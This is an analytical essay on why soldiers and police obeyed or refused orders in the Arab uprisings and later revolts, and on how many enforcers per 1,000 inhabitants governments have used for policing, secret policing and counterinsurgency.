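Libya's armed forces had 76,000 personnel from 2007 to 2010, according to *Libya* (2011), a fact sheet from the Israeli research institute INSS. Muammar Qadhafi had neglected the regular army because officers had tried to overthrow him four times. He relied instead on half a dozen paramilitary organisations and a few favoured units.

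When the uprising began, the units around Benghazi and Tobruk in the east defected almost completely, and large parts of other units deserted. Gaub estimates that the military had shrunk by about half after four months. By other figures, the army alone shrank more steeply, from over 50,000 soldiers to between 10,000 and 20,000. Most of the units that stayed effective were in the 32nd Brigade, under Qadhafi's son Khamis.

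The forces that remained nearly won. They had reached the outskirts of Benghazi, the rebels' main city, when French aircraft bombed them on 19 March, and Qadhafi held Tripoli through another five months of air strikes. Libya counts as a regime that fell, but its usable force might well have been enough to keep Qadhafi in power if no other country had intervened. Some soldiers presumably deserted because of the bombing, so Gaub's figure may understate how many would have kept fighting if they had faced only Libyan rebels.

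### Bahrain's borrowed troops

Bahrain had 1.2 million inhabitants, about 8,000 soldiers and about 11,000 police and national guards. Barany explains that the monarchy recruits Sunnis from abroad and that it avoids conscription because it does not want the Shia majority to receive weapons and training.

Hardly any of Bahrain's forces refused orders. They cleared the protesters' camp at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital on 17 February 2011, killing several people, and fired on marchers the next day. The government then pulled them back and the protesters returned. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia, and two days later Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout for good.

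The foreign troops added only about 8% to Bahrain's forces. They mostly guarded important sites instead of confronting crowds, which freed some Bahraini units for the crackdown. Their deployment probably mattered more because it showed that Saudi Arabia, which had over 200,000 more troops a short drive away, would not let the monarchy fall. The Soviet army had played a similar role in East Germany after 1953.

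Qadhafi also recruited abroad, but it didn't save him. Steinbach, an expert quoted by DW, said the core of the Libyan military came from neighbouring African and Arab states and had no emotional relationship with the Libyan people. If he is right, that may help explain why part of the force fought to the end, but whole units of Libyans still left. In Bahrain, the locals in the force had their own reasons to fear the protesters.

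### How much of his army Assad could use

The best estimate of a loyal fraction is for Syria. Holliday (2013), in *The Assad Regime*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, estimated that President Bashar al-Assad could deploy 65,000 to 75,000 of the Syrian army's 220,000 soldiers against the opposition, or 30% to 34%. Holliday reached the lower figure by adding up three parts of the army.

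| Part of the army | Assumption | Usable soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Guard and 4th Armoured Division | Full strength | 26,000 |
| Twelve special forces regiments | Two thirds of full strength | 12,000 |
| Nine conventional divisions | About one brigade from each, when a division normally has four | 27,000 |
| Total | | 65,000 |

Opposition sources gave the upper figure, saying that Assad was using a third of the army or could rely on about 70,000 soldiers. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because Holliday also relied on opposition media to locate units.

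The weakest assumption is the one about conventional divisions, which Holliday calls a rule of thumb. The total would fall to 51,500 (23% of the army) if each division could supply only half a brigade, and rise to 92,000 (42%) if each could supply two. Holliday's evidence is that most conventional brigades stayed within ten or fifteen kilometres of their bases. Satellite images of an assault on the town of Zabadani also showed only about 40 armoured vehicles, roughly one battalion, although parts of four divisions reportedly took part. But Holliday notes that many tanks may have stayed behind because they didn't work.

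Even if the total is right, it measures how many soldiers Assad trusted enough to send, not how many would have obeyed. Tens of thousands of others were confined to their barracks, and some of them might have obeyed if he had risked using them. Some of those he did send obeyed only because the security services shot or jailed soldiers who refused. One defector described the execution of ten soldiers from the 4th Armoured Division, one of the most trusted units.

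The one-third figure also covers only the army. A former insider told researchers that the security services might have 200,000 personnel, and Holliday expected a much higher proportion of them to stay loyal. If three quarters did, Assad could count on about 220,000 of 420,000 enforcers, or 52%. He also had militias, and an Iranian commander claimed in September 2012 that one of them had 50,000 members.

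Assad could hold Damascus, Homs and the coast with these forces, but not the whole country. In February 2012 he concentrated at least six of the twelve special forces regiments on Homs and retook the rebels' main stronghold there. He didn't have the troops to repeat this in the north, where rebels took much of Aleppo that summer.

The Syrian government used firepower to make up for its shortage of soldiers. It began shelling rebel areas in early 2012, then used helicopters, jets and finally ballistic missiles. In Aleppo its aircraft bombed districts that it had no troops to retake, which drove out residents and made the districts almost impossible for the rebels to govern. A few pilots and gunners could do the work of many soldiers in destroying a neighbourhood but could replace hardly any in running one, so a single estimate of how many soldiers an enforcement machine replaces would be misleading.

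### Three per cent or thirty

Estimates of Syrian defections differ by up to a factor of ten. Holliday puts them at 20% to 30% of the armed forces, which had over 300,000 personnel, including the air force and air defence. Rebel leaders, Turkish intelligence and a defector citing internal government figures gave totals between 50,000 and 100,000 in 2012. Gaub, writing a year after Holliday, says about 3% of soldiers had defected.

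Definitions may explain part of the gap, but Gaub's comparison with the US army makes the 3% figure for Syria even harder to understand. Gaub compares it with a 2% rate in the US army in 2006, which must refer mainly to soldiers who went absent rather than joined an enemy. Including absent soldiers should make the Syrian figure larger.

Another estimate fits Holliday better. Gulf News' *What is Syrian Arab Army military capability?*, written after two years of conflict, gives just over 125,000 active soldiers, of whom the government considered at most 80,000 loyal. The active total is about 95,000 below the original 220,000. Holliday estimates that up to 7,000 members of the government's forces had been killed and 30,000 wounded by November 2012. Even if all these casualties were soldiers and none of the wounded returned, another 58,000, or 26% of the original army, were missing for other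 reasons.

Gaub is probably right that the army held together. No large unit defected as a whole, and those who left were mostly ordinary soldiers and junior officers. Syria therefore shows that a ruler can lose perhaps a quarter of an army, distrust much of the rest and still have a force that fights.

### The army that stopped fighting

Assad stayed in power for another decade with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from autumn 2015, Russia. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, counts four attempts to rebuild the Syrian army between 2015 and 2018, at least three of which Russia planned, funded and administered.

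On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in north-west Syria. They took most of Aleppo within three days and Hama on 5 December. Assad announced a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but many were already abandoning their posts and changing into civilian clothes. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. The same day, the army command told soldiers they were no longer in service, according to the online encyclopedia article *Syrian Army*.

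Holliday had expected the remaining soldiers to fight on even if Assad fell, because the waverers had already left by 2013 and only die-hards were left. This was a reasonable prediction, and many of them did fight for years. By 2024, however, inflation had made their pay almost worthless, a war with Israel had weakened Hezbollah, and Russia was busy in Ukraine. Most of the army did very little during the eleven-day offensive that toppled Assad, though some former soldiers joined an armed revolt on the coast in March 2025.

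This was mass passive defection by people who had proved loyal for 13 years. They had obeyed partly because they believed the government would win, and counting loyal units in 2013 or even in October 2024 would not have revealed that.

### The five countries compared

In the table, "high" confidence means sources agree closely, "medium" means a credible source gives the figure but it is hard to check, and "low" means the figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. "General estimate" marks rounded figures of the kind found in reference works.

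| | Tunisia | Egypt | Libya | Bahrain | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Nearly 11 million: Grewal, high | About 82 million: general estimate, high | About 6 million: general estimate, high | 1.2 million: Barany, high | 23 million: Barany, high |
| Nominal force | 40,500 soldiers: Grewal, medium. 50,000 to 130,000 police: general estimate, low | Up to 1.4 million police and security staff: Barany, low. About 450,000 soldiers: general estimate, medium | 76,000 in the armed forces: INSS, medium | About 8,000 soldiers and 11,000 police and guards: general estimate, medium | 220,000 in the army: Holliday, medium. Up to 200,000 in the security services: Holliday, low |
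| Usable force | At most 55% to 75% until 13 January, if all the police obeyed: calculated from the row above, low. Very little on 14 January: Al Arabiya, medium | At most 75% until 28 January, if all the police obeyed: calculated from the row above, low. No figure for later | About 50% after four months: Gaub, medium. 20% to 40% of the army: general estimate, low | Nearly all: Barany, medium. Another 1,500 from neighbours: Barany, high | 30% to 34% of the army in early 2013: Holliday, medium to low. Close to none on 8 December 2024: *Syrian Army*, medium |
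| Who refused | Some police on the last day; the army's role is disputed | The army, by not firing | Most eastern units and many individuals | Very few | Many conscripts and junior officers; in 2024, most of the army |
| Who obeyed | Riot police, for four weeks | Police, until they withdrew | The 32nd Brigade and paramilitaries | Army and police | Elite units, security services and militias |
| What followed | Ruler fled within a month | Generals removed the ruler after 18 days | Civil war; ruler fell after foreign bombing | Monarchy survived | Civil war; ruler fell after 13 years |

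### Why the armies behaved so differently

Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, identifies two main influences on whether troops defect. Troops who receive economic or political benefits from the regime tend to stay loyal. Those who receive none tend to defect, but only if the regime looks fragile, which they judge partly by whether other countries support the opposition or send troops to help the ruler.

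This fits Tunisia, where Ben Ali had kept the army short of money and influence, and it fits the Syrian collapse of 2024 very well. It fits Egypt less well. The Egyptian military ran businesses ranging from housewares to tourism and received $1.3 billion a year from the United States, yet it abandoned Mubarak. The generals could expect to keep these benefits without him, so it matters whether benefits would end with the ruler. Nepstad's point about foreign troops also doesn't explain why Bahrain's forces obeyed in February, because Saudi troops didn't arrive until March.

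In a 2004 article, *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, Bellin argued that security forces are more willing to accept political change when they are institutionalised, with regular rules, promotion by merit and an identity separate from the ruler, because their officers can imagine keeping their careers under another ruler. *Arab Uprisings, Armed Forces, and Civil–Military Relations* applies this idea to Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Bahrain, and adds the army's relationship with the population as a second factor.

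Institutionalisation explains well why Tunisia differed from Libya, where a personalised army broke apart. It explains Syria less well if Gaub is right that Assad's father had professionalised the army and rewarded performance, because that army still fought for the regime. Gaub attributes this to Syrian officers barely distinguishing the regime from the state. If so, institutionalisation predicts restraint only when officers see the ruler as replaceable, which is hard to know before they replace him.

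Sectarian recruitment is the most convincing explanation for military loyalty in Bahrain and Syria in 2011. Derek Lutterbeck compared methods of coup-proofing in the region and found that appointing people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler created the strongest bonds. Material benefits and rival forces did not keep the Tunisian and Egyptian armies loyal. Like Assad, most of his senior commanders were from the Alawite minority, which made up about 12% to 15% of Syria's population, and they feared revenge if he fell.

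But sources disagree about the sectarian makeup of Syria's officer corps. Gulf News says about 70% of career officers were Alawites, while Gaub says two thirds of the generals were not. Sectarian recruitment also can't explain why Tunisia and Egypt differed, since neither army had a sectarian core. In Yemen, the most important general to defect, Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, came from President Saleh's own tribe. And in 2024 Alawite officers had at least as much to fear from a Sunni victory as in 2011, but many of them went home.

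All three explanations treat an army largely as a unit, but a conscript and a general face very different choices. Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl (2016) therefore examine separately how people at different levels of the hierarchy choose to leave, resist or stay loyal. This approach fits Syria, where ordinary soldiers left and senior commanders mostly stayed.

### Bangladesh, Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

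More recent uprisings are a fairer test of these explanations, because nobody could have designed the theories to fit them.

In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against quotas for government jobs. The police, other security forces and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. On the night of 4 August the army's leaders reportedly decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India the next day.

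The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, later said the UN had warned the Bangladeshi army that it could lose its place in peacekeeping missions if it joined the crackdown. These missions are an important source of income for its soldiers. The army said it knew of no such warning. If Türk is right, the income from these missions was a benefit of the kind Nepstad describes, but it came from outside the country and gave soldiers a reason to disobey.

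On 8 September 2025, police in Nepal fired on young people protesting against corruption and a social media ban, and 19 people died that day. The next day crowds burned parliament and other government buildings, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army did little to stop the crowds until that night, when it took control of the streets. It then helped arrange an interim government.

Protests in Madagascar began later that month over water and power cuts. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, urged others to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds in the capital. Part of the gendarmerie followed, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power within days. This is probably the recent case closest to Granovetter's cascade model. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so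 other soldiers knew its mutinies could succeed. Because the unit's work is administrative, counting combat troops would not have shown its importance.

Iran's government survived the protests that began among Tehran shopkeepers on 28 December 2025, after the currency had collapsed, and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January 2026 security forces killed very large numbers of people. The government acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, and human rights groups put the number much higher. No unit is known to have changed sides, and the protests faded later that month. But the authorities had shut down the internet, so smaller refusals to obey orders could easily have gone unreported.

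The figures in this table are general estimates. The usable fractions for Bangladesh and Nepal assume that all the police obeyed orders and that none of the army would have.

| | Bangladesh, 2024 | Nepal, 2025 | Madagascar, 2025 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 172 million: high | About 30 million: high | About 32 million: high | About 90 million: high |
| Nominal force | About 160,000 soldiers and over 200,000 police: medium | About 95,000 soldiers and 115,000 police: medium | About 13,500 soldiers and 8,000 gendarmes: medium | About 600,000 in the armed forces: medium. Police and militia come on top: low |
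| Usable force | About 55% until 4 August: low | About 55% on 8 September: low | No figure before 11 October; little by 14 October: low | Nearly all, as far as is known: low |
| Who refused | The army's leaders | The army, by standing aside | CAPSAT, then others | No known units |
| Who obeyed | Police and other security forces | Police | Gendarmes and police, until 11 October | Revolutionary Guards, militia and police |
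| What followed | Ruler fled | Ruler resigned | Military takeover | Government outlasted the protests |

Madagascar doesn't fit Bellin's argument well, because its army broke with the ruler quickly despite a long history of political factions. Iran doesn't fit accounts based on sect, since its enforcers stayed loyal even though most of them share a religion with most of the protesters. Iran also goes against Nepstad's argument that troops tend to defect when a regime looks fragile. Israel and the United States had bombed the country in June 2025, and few governments looked more isolated, but its troops didn't act as if it were fragile. Her argument that troops stay loyal when they benefit from the regime fits Iran well, because the Revolutionary Guards own large parts of the economy and would probably lose them under a new government.

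### The range of usable fractions

Among the regimes that survived, the usable share of forces ranged from about a third of the army in the first years of Syria's war to nearly all forces in Bahrain and Iran. Among those that fell, it ranged from almost nothing in Syria in December 2024 to between 20% and 50% in Libya. In Tunisia, Bangladesh and Nepal, it may have been above 50% until a day or so before the regimes fell.

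These ranges overlap too much to give a cut-off. A third of the Syrian army, with tanks and aircraft, kept Assad in power for years, while more than half of Nepal's enforcers could not protect parliament for two days. Nepal's usable enforcers were police, and once crowds had overwhelmed them, the government had nothing else to send. Assad's willingness to destroy cities also made a difference.

The sample is too small and too oddly chosen to support a finer estimate. People remember these nine countries because something dramatic happened in them. Barany, for instance, chose Arab countries with considerable bloodshed. The sample omits rulers whose forces were so obviously loyal that few people dared to protest, so it probably understates how often a high usable fraction keeps a ruler safe. The cases also influenced each other. Egyptians had just watched Ben Ali flee when they filled Tahrir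 Square, and protesters in Madagascar had seen Nepal's government fall a few weeks earlier.

The estimates depend on how each revolt ended. Where the ruler fell, the count of refusals is inflated by soldiers who joined the winning side late. Where the ruler survived, soldiers who stalled have good reason to keep quiet about it. Syria, the only case with a detailed estimate, belongs in both groups because Assad survived the uprising for years and then fell in December 2024. A researcher who stopped counting that October would have concluded that a third of an army was enough to keep a ruler in power.

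## Police, secret police and troops per inhabitant

In 2013, Assad could use only part of the Syrian army, about 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, which was enough to hold Damascus but not Aleppo. It isn't obvious whether 3 is a small number, since New York has more police officers than that per 1,000 residents, and Britain had about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people in Northern Ireland. Force density, the number of enforcers per inhabitant, still lets us compare countries of different sizes, and it is a suitable measure when the task is to rule an unwilling population for years.

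### Ordinary police

*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995) put the United States at 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people and found similar ratios in Britain and other European countries. Big cities tend to have more. *Boots on the Ground* (McGrath 2006), a US Army history of troop numbers in past operations, gives an average of 4.1 per 1,000 people for large American city forces.

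Autocracies don't always have more police than democracies. The table combines figures from these two studies, general estimates, and figures calculated from the numbers already given for the Arab uprisings and Bangladesh.

| Place and date | Officers per 1,000 | Who counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1990s | 2.3 | Sworn officers (3.1 with civilian staff) | Quinlivan |
| New York City, about 2005 | 4.9 | Sworn officers | McGrath |
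| England and Wales, 2024 | About 2.4 | Sworn officers | General estimate |
| France, early 2020s | About 3.5 | National police and gendarmes (about 2 without gendarmes) | General estimate |
| India, early 2020s | About 1.5 | State police | General estimate |
| China, about 2020 | About 1.4 | Regular police only | General estimate |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | About 1.2 | Police | General estimate |
| Russia, early 2020s | 5 to 6 | Interior ministry police (about 2 more with the National Guard) | General estimate |
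| Bahrain, 2011 | About 9 | Police and national guards | General estimate |
| Egypt, 2011 | Up to 17 | Police and security services | Barany |

China has fewer regular police per inhabitant than the United States. Egypt may have had seven times as many, but its police still lost control of Cairo in four days.

The figures vary partly because definitions of police vary. Gendarmes are soldiers with police duties, and leaving them out would cut the French figure by more than a third. China and Russia also have interior troops, military units that mainly deal with unrest at home. China's are called the People's Armed Police but usually appear in military statistics.

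Headcounts of part-time forces are a less reliable guide to how many people will serve than headcounts of full-time forces. East Germany's workers' militia had around 200,000 members on paper, or 12 per 1,000 inhabitants. Counting them would make the country one of the most heavily policed in the world, but about half the members of the militia companies called up in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 did not report for duty.

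International statistics don't remove the differences in how countries define police. Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023) uses a United Nations survey in which governments report their own numbers, and the set of countries that answered changed from year to year between 1973 and 2015. If two countries' figures differ by less than a factor of two, the gap may therefore reflect only different definitions.

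### Secret police and informants

Secret police forces vary in size far more than ordinary police forces. Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police* gives the ratio of internal security staff to population for nine dictatorships, and the highest is about 80 times the lowest. Thomson's *Watching the Watchers*, a study of communist secret police in Central and Eastern Europe, adds figures for the early 1950s. The table shows all of these figures in the same unit.

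| Secret police or internal security force | Staff per 1,000 | Staff and informants per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad under Habré, 1982–90 | 0.1 | | Greitens |
| Soviet Union | 0.2 | | Greitens |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 0.2 | | Greitens |
| Chile, early 1970s | 0.4 | | Greitens |
| Gestapo, about 1940 | 0.5 | | Greitens |
| Philippines under Marcos, 1980s | 0.9 | | Greitens |
| Poland, early 1950s | 1.4 | | Thomson |
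| East Germany, early 1950s | 0.6 | | Thomson |
| East Germany, later | 6 | 15 | Greitens |
| Taiwan | 8 | | Greitens |
| North Korea, 2012 | 8 | 25 | Greitens |

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or 5.5 per 1,000 East Germans, which is close to Greitens's figure. Estimates of its informants generally range from 170,000 to 190,000. The Stasi is well known but not typical of secret police forces, and Greitens calls its reach into society highly unusual.

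The KGB is harder to measure. It had an estimated staff of around 480,000 in the last years of the Soviet Union, or 1.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. Almost half were border guards, and others worked abroad or ran government communications, so the number watching Soviet citizens was below 0.9 per 1,000. Greitens's ratio of one to 5,830 inhabitants would mean fewer than 50,000 people even for the 1991 population of 290 million, so it must cover a much narrower group or an earlier period.

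The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about 32,000 personnel in 1944, or 0.4 per 1,000 people in a population of about 80 million. Only around half of them were investigators. Relative to population, the Gestapo was less than a tenth as large as the Stasi, even though Nazi Germany was far more violent than East Germany. But it worked alongside a large uniformed police force, the SS, and Nazi party wardens who kept an eye on their neighbours.

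### Why a small force can be enough

A secret police force can be small if citizens inform on each other, because its officers then need to do less surveillance themselves. The historian Robert Gellately, who studied surviving Gestapo files, found that many investigations began with a tip from an ordinary citizen.

Whether people inform depends partly on how the ruler has organised the force. Greitens argues that preventing coups requires several rival agencies staffed by a trusted group, while preventing popular unrest requires a single agency that recruits from all of society, because its officers and informants hear what people in every part of it are saying. Dictators cannot fully do both, so they organise for whichever threat worries them most when they take power.

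A single, inclusive agency can identify opponents early and arrest or intimidate a few of them before a crowd forms. Fragmented and exclusive agencies know less, so they harm more people who have done nothing, and their officers also have career and social reasons to escalate. To show how much dictatorships differ in their use of violence, Greitens notes that military governments killed 18 people a year in Brazil and 1,280 in Argentina.

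Fear can also let a regime employ fewer police. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, describe how deterrence reduces the work of the police, because people who expect to be caught don't act against the regime. But a force has to earn its reputation first, so they expected new secret police to be more violent than old ones.

In data on non-democracies from 1950 to 2018, covering about 5,500 country-years, countries with a secret police force had more physical repression, such as torture and killings, by almost half a standard deviation on a human rights scale. The difference was clear only in the force's first three years. It was also clear only where at least two rival paramilitary forces existed, which fits Greitens's view that fragmented security forces make repression more violent.

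These results are correlations, and a ruler who founds a secret police force may already be planning a crackdown. Mehrl and Choulis's study makes it plausible that an established force can rely on its reputation, but they recorded only whether a force existed, not its size, so we can't tell from their data how small such a force can become before people stop fearing it.

### Why a large force can be a bad sign

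Rulers hire more secret police when they are afraid, so a large force may be evidence of weak control. In the early 1950s, East Germany's Stasi was the smallest secret police force in the region relative to population. It grew about ninefold per inhabitant in the decades after the revolt of June 1953. According to Mehrl and Choulis, Romania's Securitate had 42,187 informants in 1951 and around 450,000 in 1989, or about one for every 50 Romanians. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceausescu, was overthrown and shot in December 1989.

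The agencies also have their own reasons to grow. Mehrl and Choulis point out that a secret police force competes with other forces for money and that the ruler may see it as a threat. It can justify its existence by finding enemies, and the ruler depends on it to know how many there are. During Stalin's terror, Soviet officers had to meet arrest quotas whether or not the people they arrested had done anything.

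A large secret police force doesn't always mean that a regime is in trouble. Taiwan's was larger than the Stasi relative to population, and Greitens reports that state violence there fell after the regime's early years. North Korea's is larger still, and its government has outlived almost every other communist dictatorship. Perhaps we can conclude only that the size of a secret police force reflects both how much it can do and how much the ruler thinks it has to do, and that a headcount can't separate the two.

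Informants also complicate the count of enforcers who can refuse. They can fail the ruler without disobeying an order, by reporting nothing useful. This passive defection goes unnoticed until the ruler needs the information, and a camera would be more reliable than an informant in this respect.

### Where 20 per 1,000 came from

Governments that face armed resistance need far more people than these police numbers suggest. The best-known estimate, usually attributed to Quinlivan, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, is 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. He argued that the required force depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas. Most of the force guards towns and villages and cuts the insurgents off from food and recruits, which takes roughly the same number of people whether there are 500 guerrillas or 5,000.

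Quinlivan illustrated this with a few operations, sorted by force size per 1,000 inhabitants. A US police force in occupied Germany needed only 2.2 per 1,000 to keep public order and control the black market. India used 5.7 against Sikh militants in Punjab, in a campaign that human rights groups said involved hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. The United States used 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The figure of 20 comes from two British campaigns, against communist guerrillas in Malaya in the early 1950s and in Northern Ireland.

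Quinlivan wrote that these cases illustrated the argument but did not prove it, and that not all of them were victories. Later users of the ratio dropped these caveats. A 2006 US Army and Marine Corps manual gave 20 per 1,000 as the minimum for an effective counterinsurgency, a campaign to defeat an armed rebellion, and journalists and officials then used that figure to argue about troop levels in Iraq. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, a review of this research, counts 13 cases in total behind Quinlivan's conclusions.

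McGrath recalculated troop levels for seven operations that he considered successful, from the Philippines in 1899 to Kosovo in 1999. The average was 10.76 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 13.26 including local forces and police. He proposed 13.26 as a starting point for planning and suggested that almost a third of the force should do police work.

McGrath also criticised Quinlivan's count for Malaya, which is worth going through because it shows how much depends on who counts:

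- McGrath put the number of regular soldiers at about 30,000, which gives roughly 6 per 1,000.
- Quinlivan counted 40,000 soldiers and added 71,100 police and special constables, which gives 20.
- McGrath's own total, including local forces, comes to about 25, partly because he used an earlier and smaller estimate of the population.
- Adding the 210,000 members of the Home Guard, many of them unarmed or inactive, to Quinlivan's count would give 58.

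Quinlivan's count for Cambodia in the early 1990s understates the number of enforcers because it omits the Cambodian police. The UN had about 20,000 soldiers and police there, or 2.2 per 1,000 inhabitants, but it was supervising some 60,000 Cambodian police. With them, the density was nearly 9 per 1,000.

McGrath's average also may not show how many soldiers were needed. Most of the seven operations were occupations of defeated countries or peacekeeping missions, and the number of soldiers the army sent depended partly on how many were available, so it may have sent more or fewer than it needed.

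### From 2.8 to 40, or no threshold at all

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led the US government to pay for better data, and larger studies followed. They made the disagreement worse.

| Study | Conflicts | Inhabitants in the denominator | Finding on force density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinlivan, 1995 | 13 | Mostly the whole country | About 20 in the hardest cases |
| McGrath, 2006 | 7 | The occupied country or zone | Average of 13, with local forces |
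| Center for Army Analysis, 2009 | 42 | The whole country | At least 2.8, more as violence rises |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2010 | 41 | The area of operations | 50% chance of success at 16, 75% at 40 |
| Friedman, 2011 | 171 | The area of operations | Slightly better chances with more troops, but no threshold |

Steven Goode, an analyst at the Center for Army Analysis, a US Army research office, studied how many soldiers it takes to stop and reverse a given level of insurgent violence. He concluded that the minimum was 2.8 per 1,000 residents, the Dupuy Institute reports. This minimum applies to the mildest conflicts, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Quinlivan's figure of 20 per 1,000 for severe ones. Assad had almost exactly 2.8 usable soldiers per 1,000 residents in a very severe conflict.

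The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Defense Department, looked at outcomes instead. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, fitted a curve that estimates the chance of success at each density. A density of about 16 gave a 50% chance and about 40 gave 75%. A logistic curve through those two points has the formula

$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.046\,(d - 16)}}$$

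where *d* is the number of troops per 1,000 inhabitants and *P* is the chance of success. At 20 per 1,000, the famous minimum, the chance is about 55%. At zero it is 32%, so a government with no troops at all would avoid defeat in a third of insurgencies. The curve is clearly unreliable at very low densities.

The raw counts show a similar pattern. The government side succeeded in 15 of the 18 conflicts with a density of at least 40 per 1,000 inhabitants, but in only four of the eight with a density between 20 and 40. Three governments lost with more than 50 per 1,000, which Kneece and colleagues took as evidence that strategy and politics matter at least as much as numbers.

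Jeffrey Friedman used the largest sample and ran more statistical tests than the earlier studies. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, he found that more troops per inhabitant were associated with better results, but found no support for 20 per 1,000 or any other benchmark. In his analysis, raising the density from 5 to 80 per 1,000 increased the probability of success by less than 15%. On the Institute for Defense Analyses' curve, the same change would raise it from 38% to 95%.

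### Why the studies disagree

Estimates of force density disagree partly because they divide by different populations. Insurgents rarely fight everywhere in a country, so dividing by the whole population understates the force's density where the fighting took place. For Northern Ireland, Quinlivan divided about 32,000 soldiers and police by 1.6 million inhabitants and got 20 per 1,000. Using the peak force of about 48,000 gives 30 per 1,000, and dividing that force by only the roughly 750,000 people in the contested areas gives 64.

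Kneece and colleagues found that force density in the area of operations matched outcomes better than force density in the whole country. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* also describes the narrower measure as more useful. But researchers have to decide where the contested area's boundary was, often decades later, and they have drawn it differently for the same war.

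The definition of success matters even more. Kneece and colleagues counted a conflict as a success if the insurgents did not win militarily, even if they later got what they wanted politically. Under that definition, a link between density and success as strong as the one they found would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. When they tested for outright victories, the figure rose to 25%, which is far too high to rule out chance. They acknowledge that their result also disappears if they use the population of the whole country or score several disputed conflicts as losses.

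Many conflicts are disputed in this way. Kneece and colleagues compared 36 conflicts that appeared in five datasets, and all five recorded the same outcome for only 11. This disagreement makes it hard to find the density at which governments win.

Studies that start from the same data can still reach different results because they choose different cases. Three studies each used a different subset of the Center for Army Analysis's database of conflicts. A team at the Center dropped force density from its model because density didn't predict the outcome, Goode derived the minimum of 2.8, and Kneece and colleagues got 16 and 40. The Dupuy Institute, which collected the underlying data, found no link between density and outcome in 83 cases.

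Even if everybody agreed on the data, comparing success rates would understate what extra soldiers achieve, because governments send more troops to wars that are going badly. A country with 80 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants probably faces a stronger insurgency than one with 5. This bias could explain part of the small effect Friedman found.

The other problem is that all these studies count nominal force. In the Cuban revolution, Fulgencio Batista lost with an army of about 30,000, or 9.5 soldiers per 1,000 people in the contested area. Argentina's security forces won in the 1970s with a density not much higher, 11.4 per 1,000. But many of Batista's soldiers had stopped fighting by the end of 1958, so his usable force was far smaller than the number in the datasets. Estimates of how many obedient enforcers a government needs should therefore be lower than these densities, but nobody has worked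 out by how much.

Most of the famous cases also involve foreign armies, whereas a ruler facing a revolt usually has forces from the same country. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that governments fighting at home needed lower force densities than armies fighting abroad. Kneece and colleagues similarly found that forces mostly from developed countries were less likely to succeed. Local soldiers speak the language and know whom to ask, but they are also more likely to have relatives on the other side.

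### Japan and India with few foreign troops

Among the operations McGrath studied, the occupation of Japan after the Second World War had the lowest troop density. At the peak, the United States had 4.9 soldiers there per 1,000 inhabitants, or about 350,000 for a population of some 72 million. American planners had wanted 8.3 per 1,000 because they feared serious resistance, which did not occur.

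The occupation authorities mostly gave instructions to the Japanese government, which did most of the governing. The emperor had told his subjects to accept the surrender, and the ministries, courts and police stayed at work. Adding the Japanese police raises McGrath's density only to 6.2, but no count of enforcers includes the tax officials, teachers and railway workers who also kept working. Without them, the Americans would have needed many more people, most of whom would have had to speak Japanese.

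British India is a more extreme case. In the 1930s Britain had roughly 60,000 of its own soldiers there among about 350 million people, or fewer than 0.2 per 1,000. Indian soldiers and police brought the total to a little over 1 per 1,000, fewer than the police alone in most countries today. These figures are general estimates. Indian princes ruled almost a quarter of the population under British supervision. Elsewhere, Indians held most of the clerical and police jobs, and landholders and village headmen helped to collect taxes and report trouble.

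Britain could therefore rule India with few of its own people as long as enough Indians worked for it, and it was mostly those Indians who could check its power by refusing orders. In 1930 two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against protesters in Peshawar, and the army court-martialled them. In 1946 a mutiny spread through much of the Royal Indian Navy. Historians disagree about how much the mutiny hastened independence the following year, but Britain didn't have enough soldiers of its own to replace the Indian forces.

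Replacing all 60,000 British soldiers with machines would have made almost no difference to Britain's dependence on Indians. To end that dependence, Britain would have had to replace the Indian soldiers and police, and probably the clerks and headmen as well.

### What each number can be used for

For routine rule, the relevant ratios are those for police, mostly between 1 and 6 officers per 1,000 inhabitants, and for secret police, usually below 1 per 1,000. They are low because nearly everybody obeys most laws without seeing a police officer. They measure the force needed to deal with the exceptions, so they can't be used to predict what a government would need if half the population stopped paying taxes.

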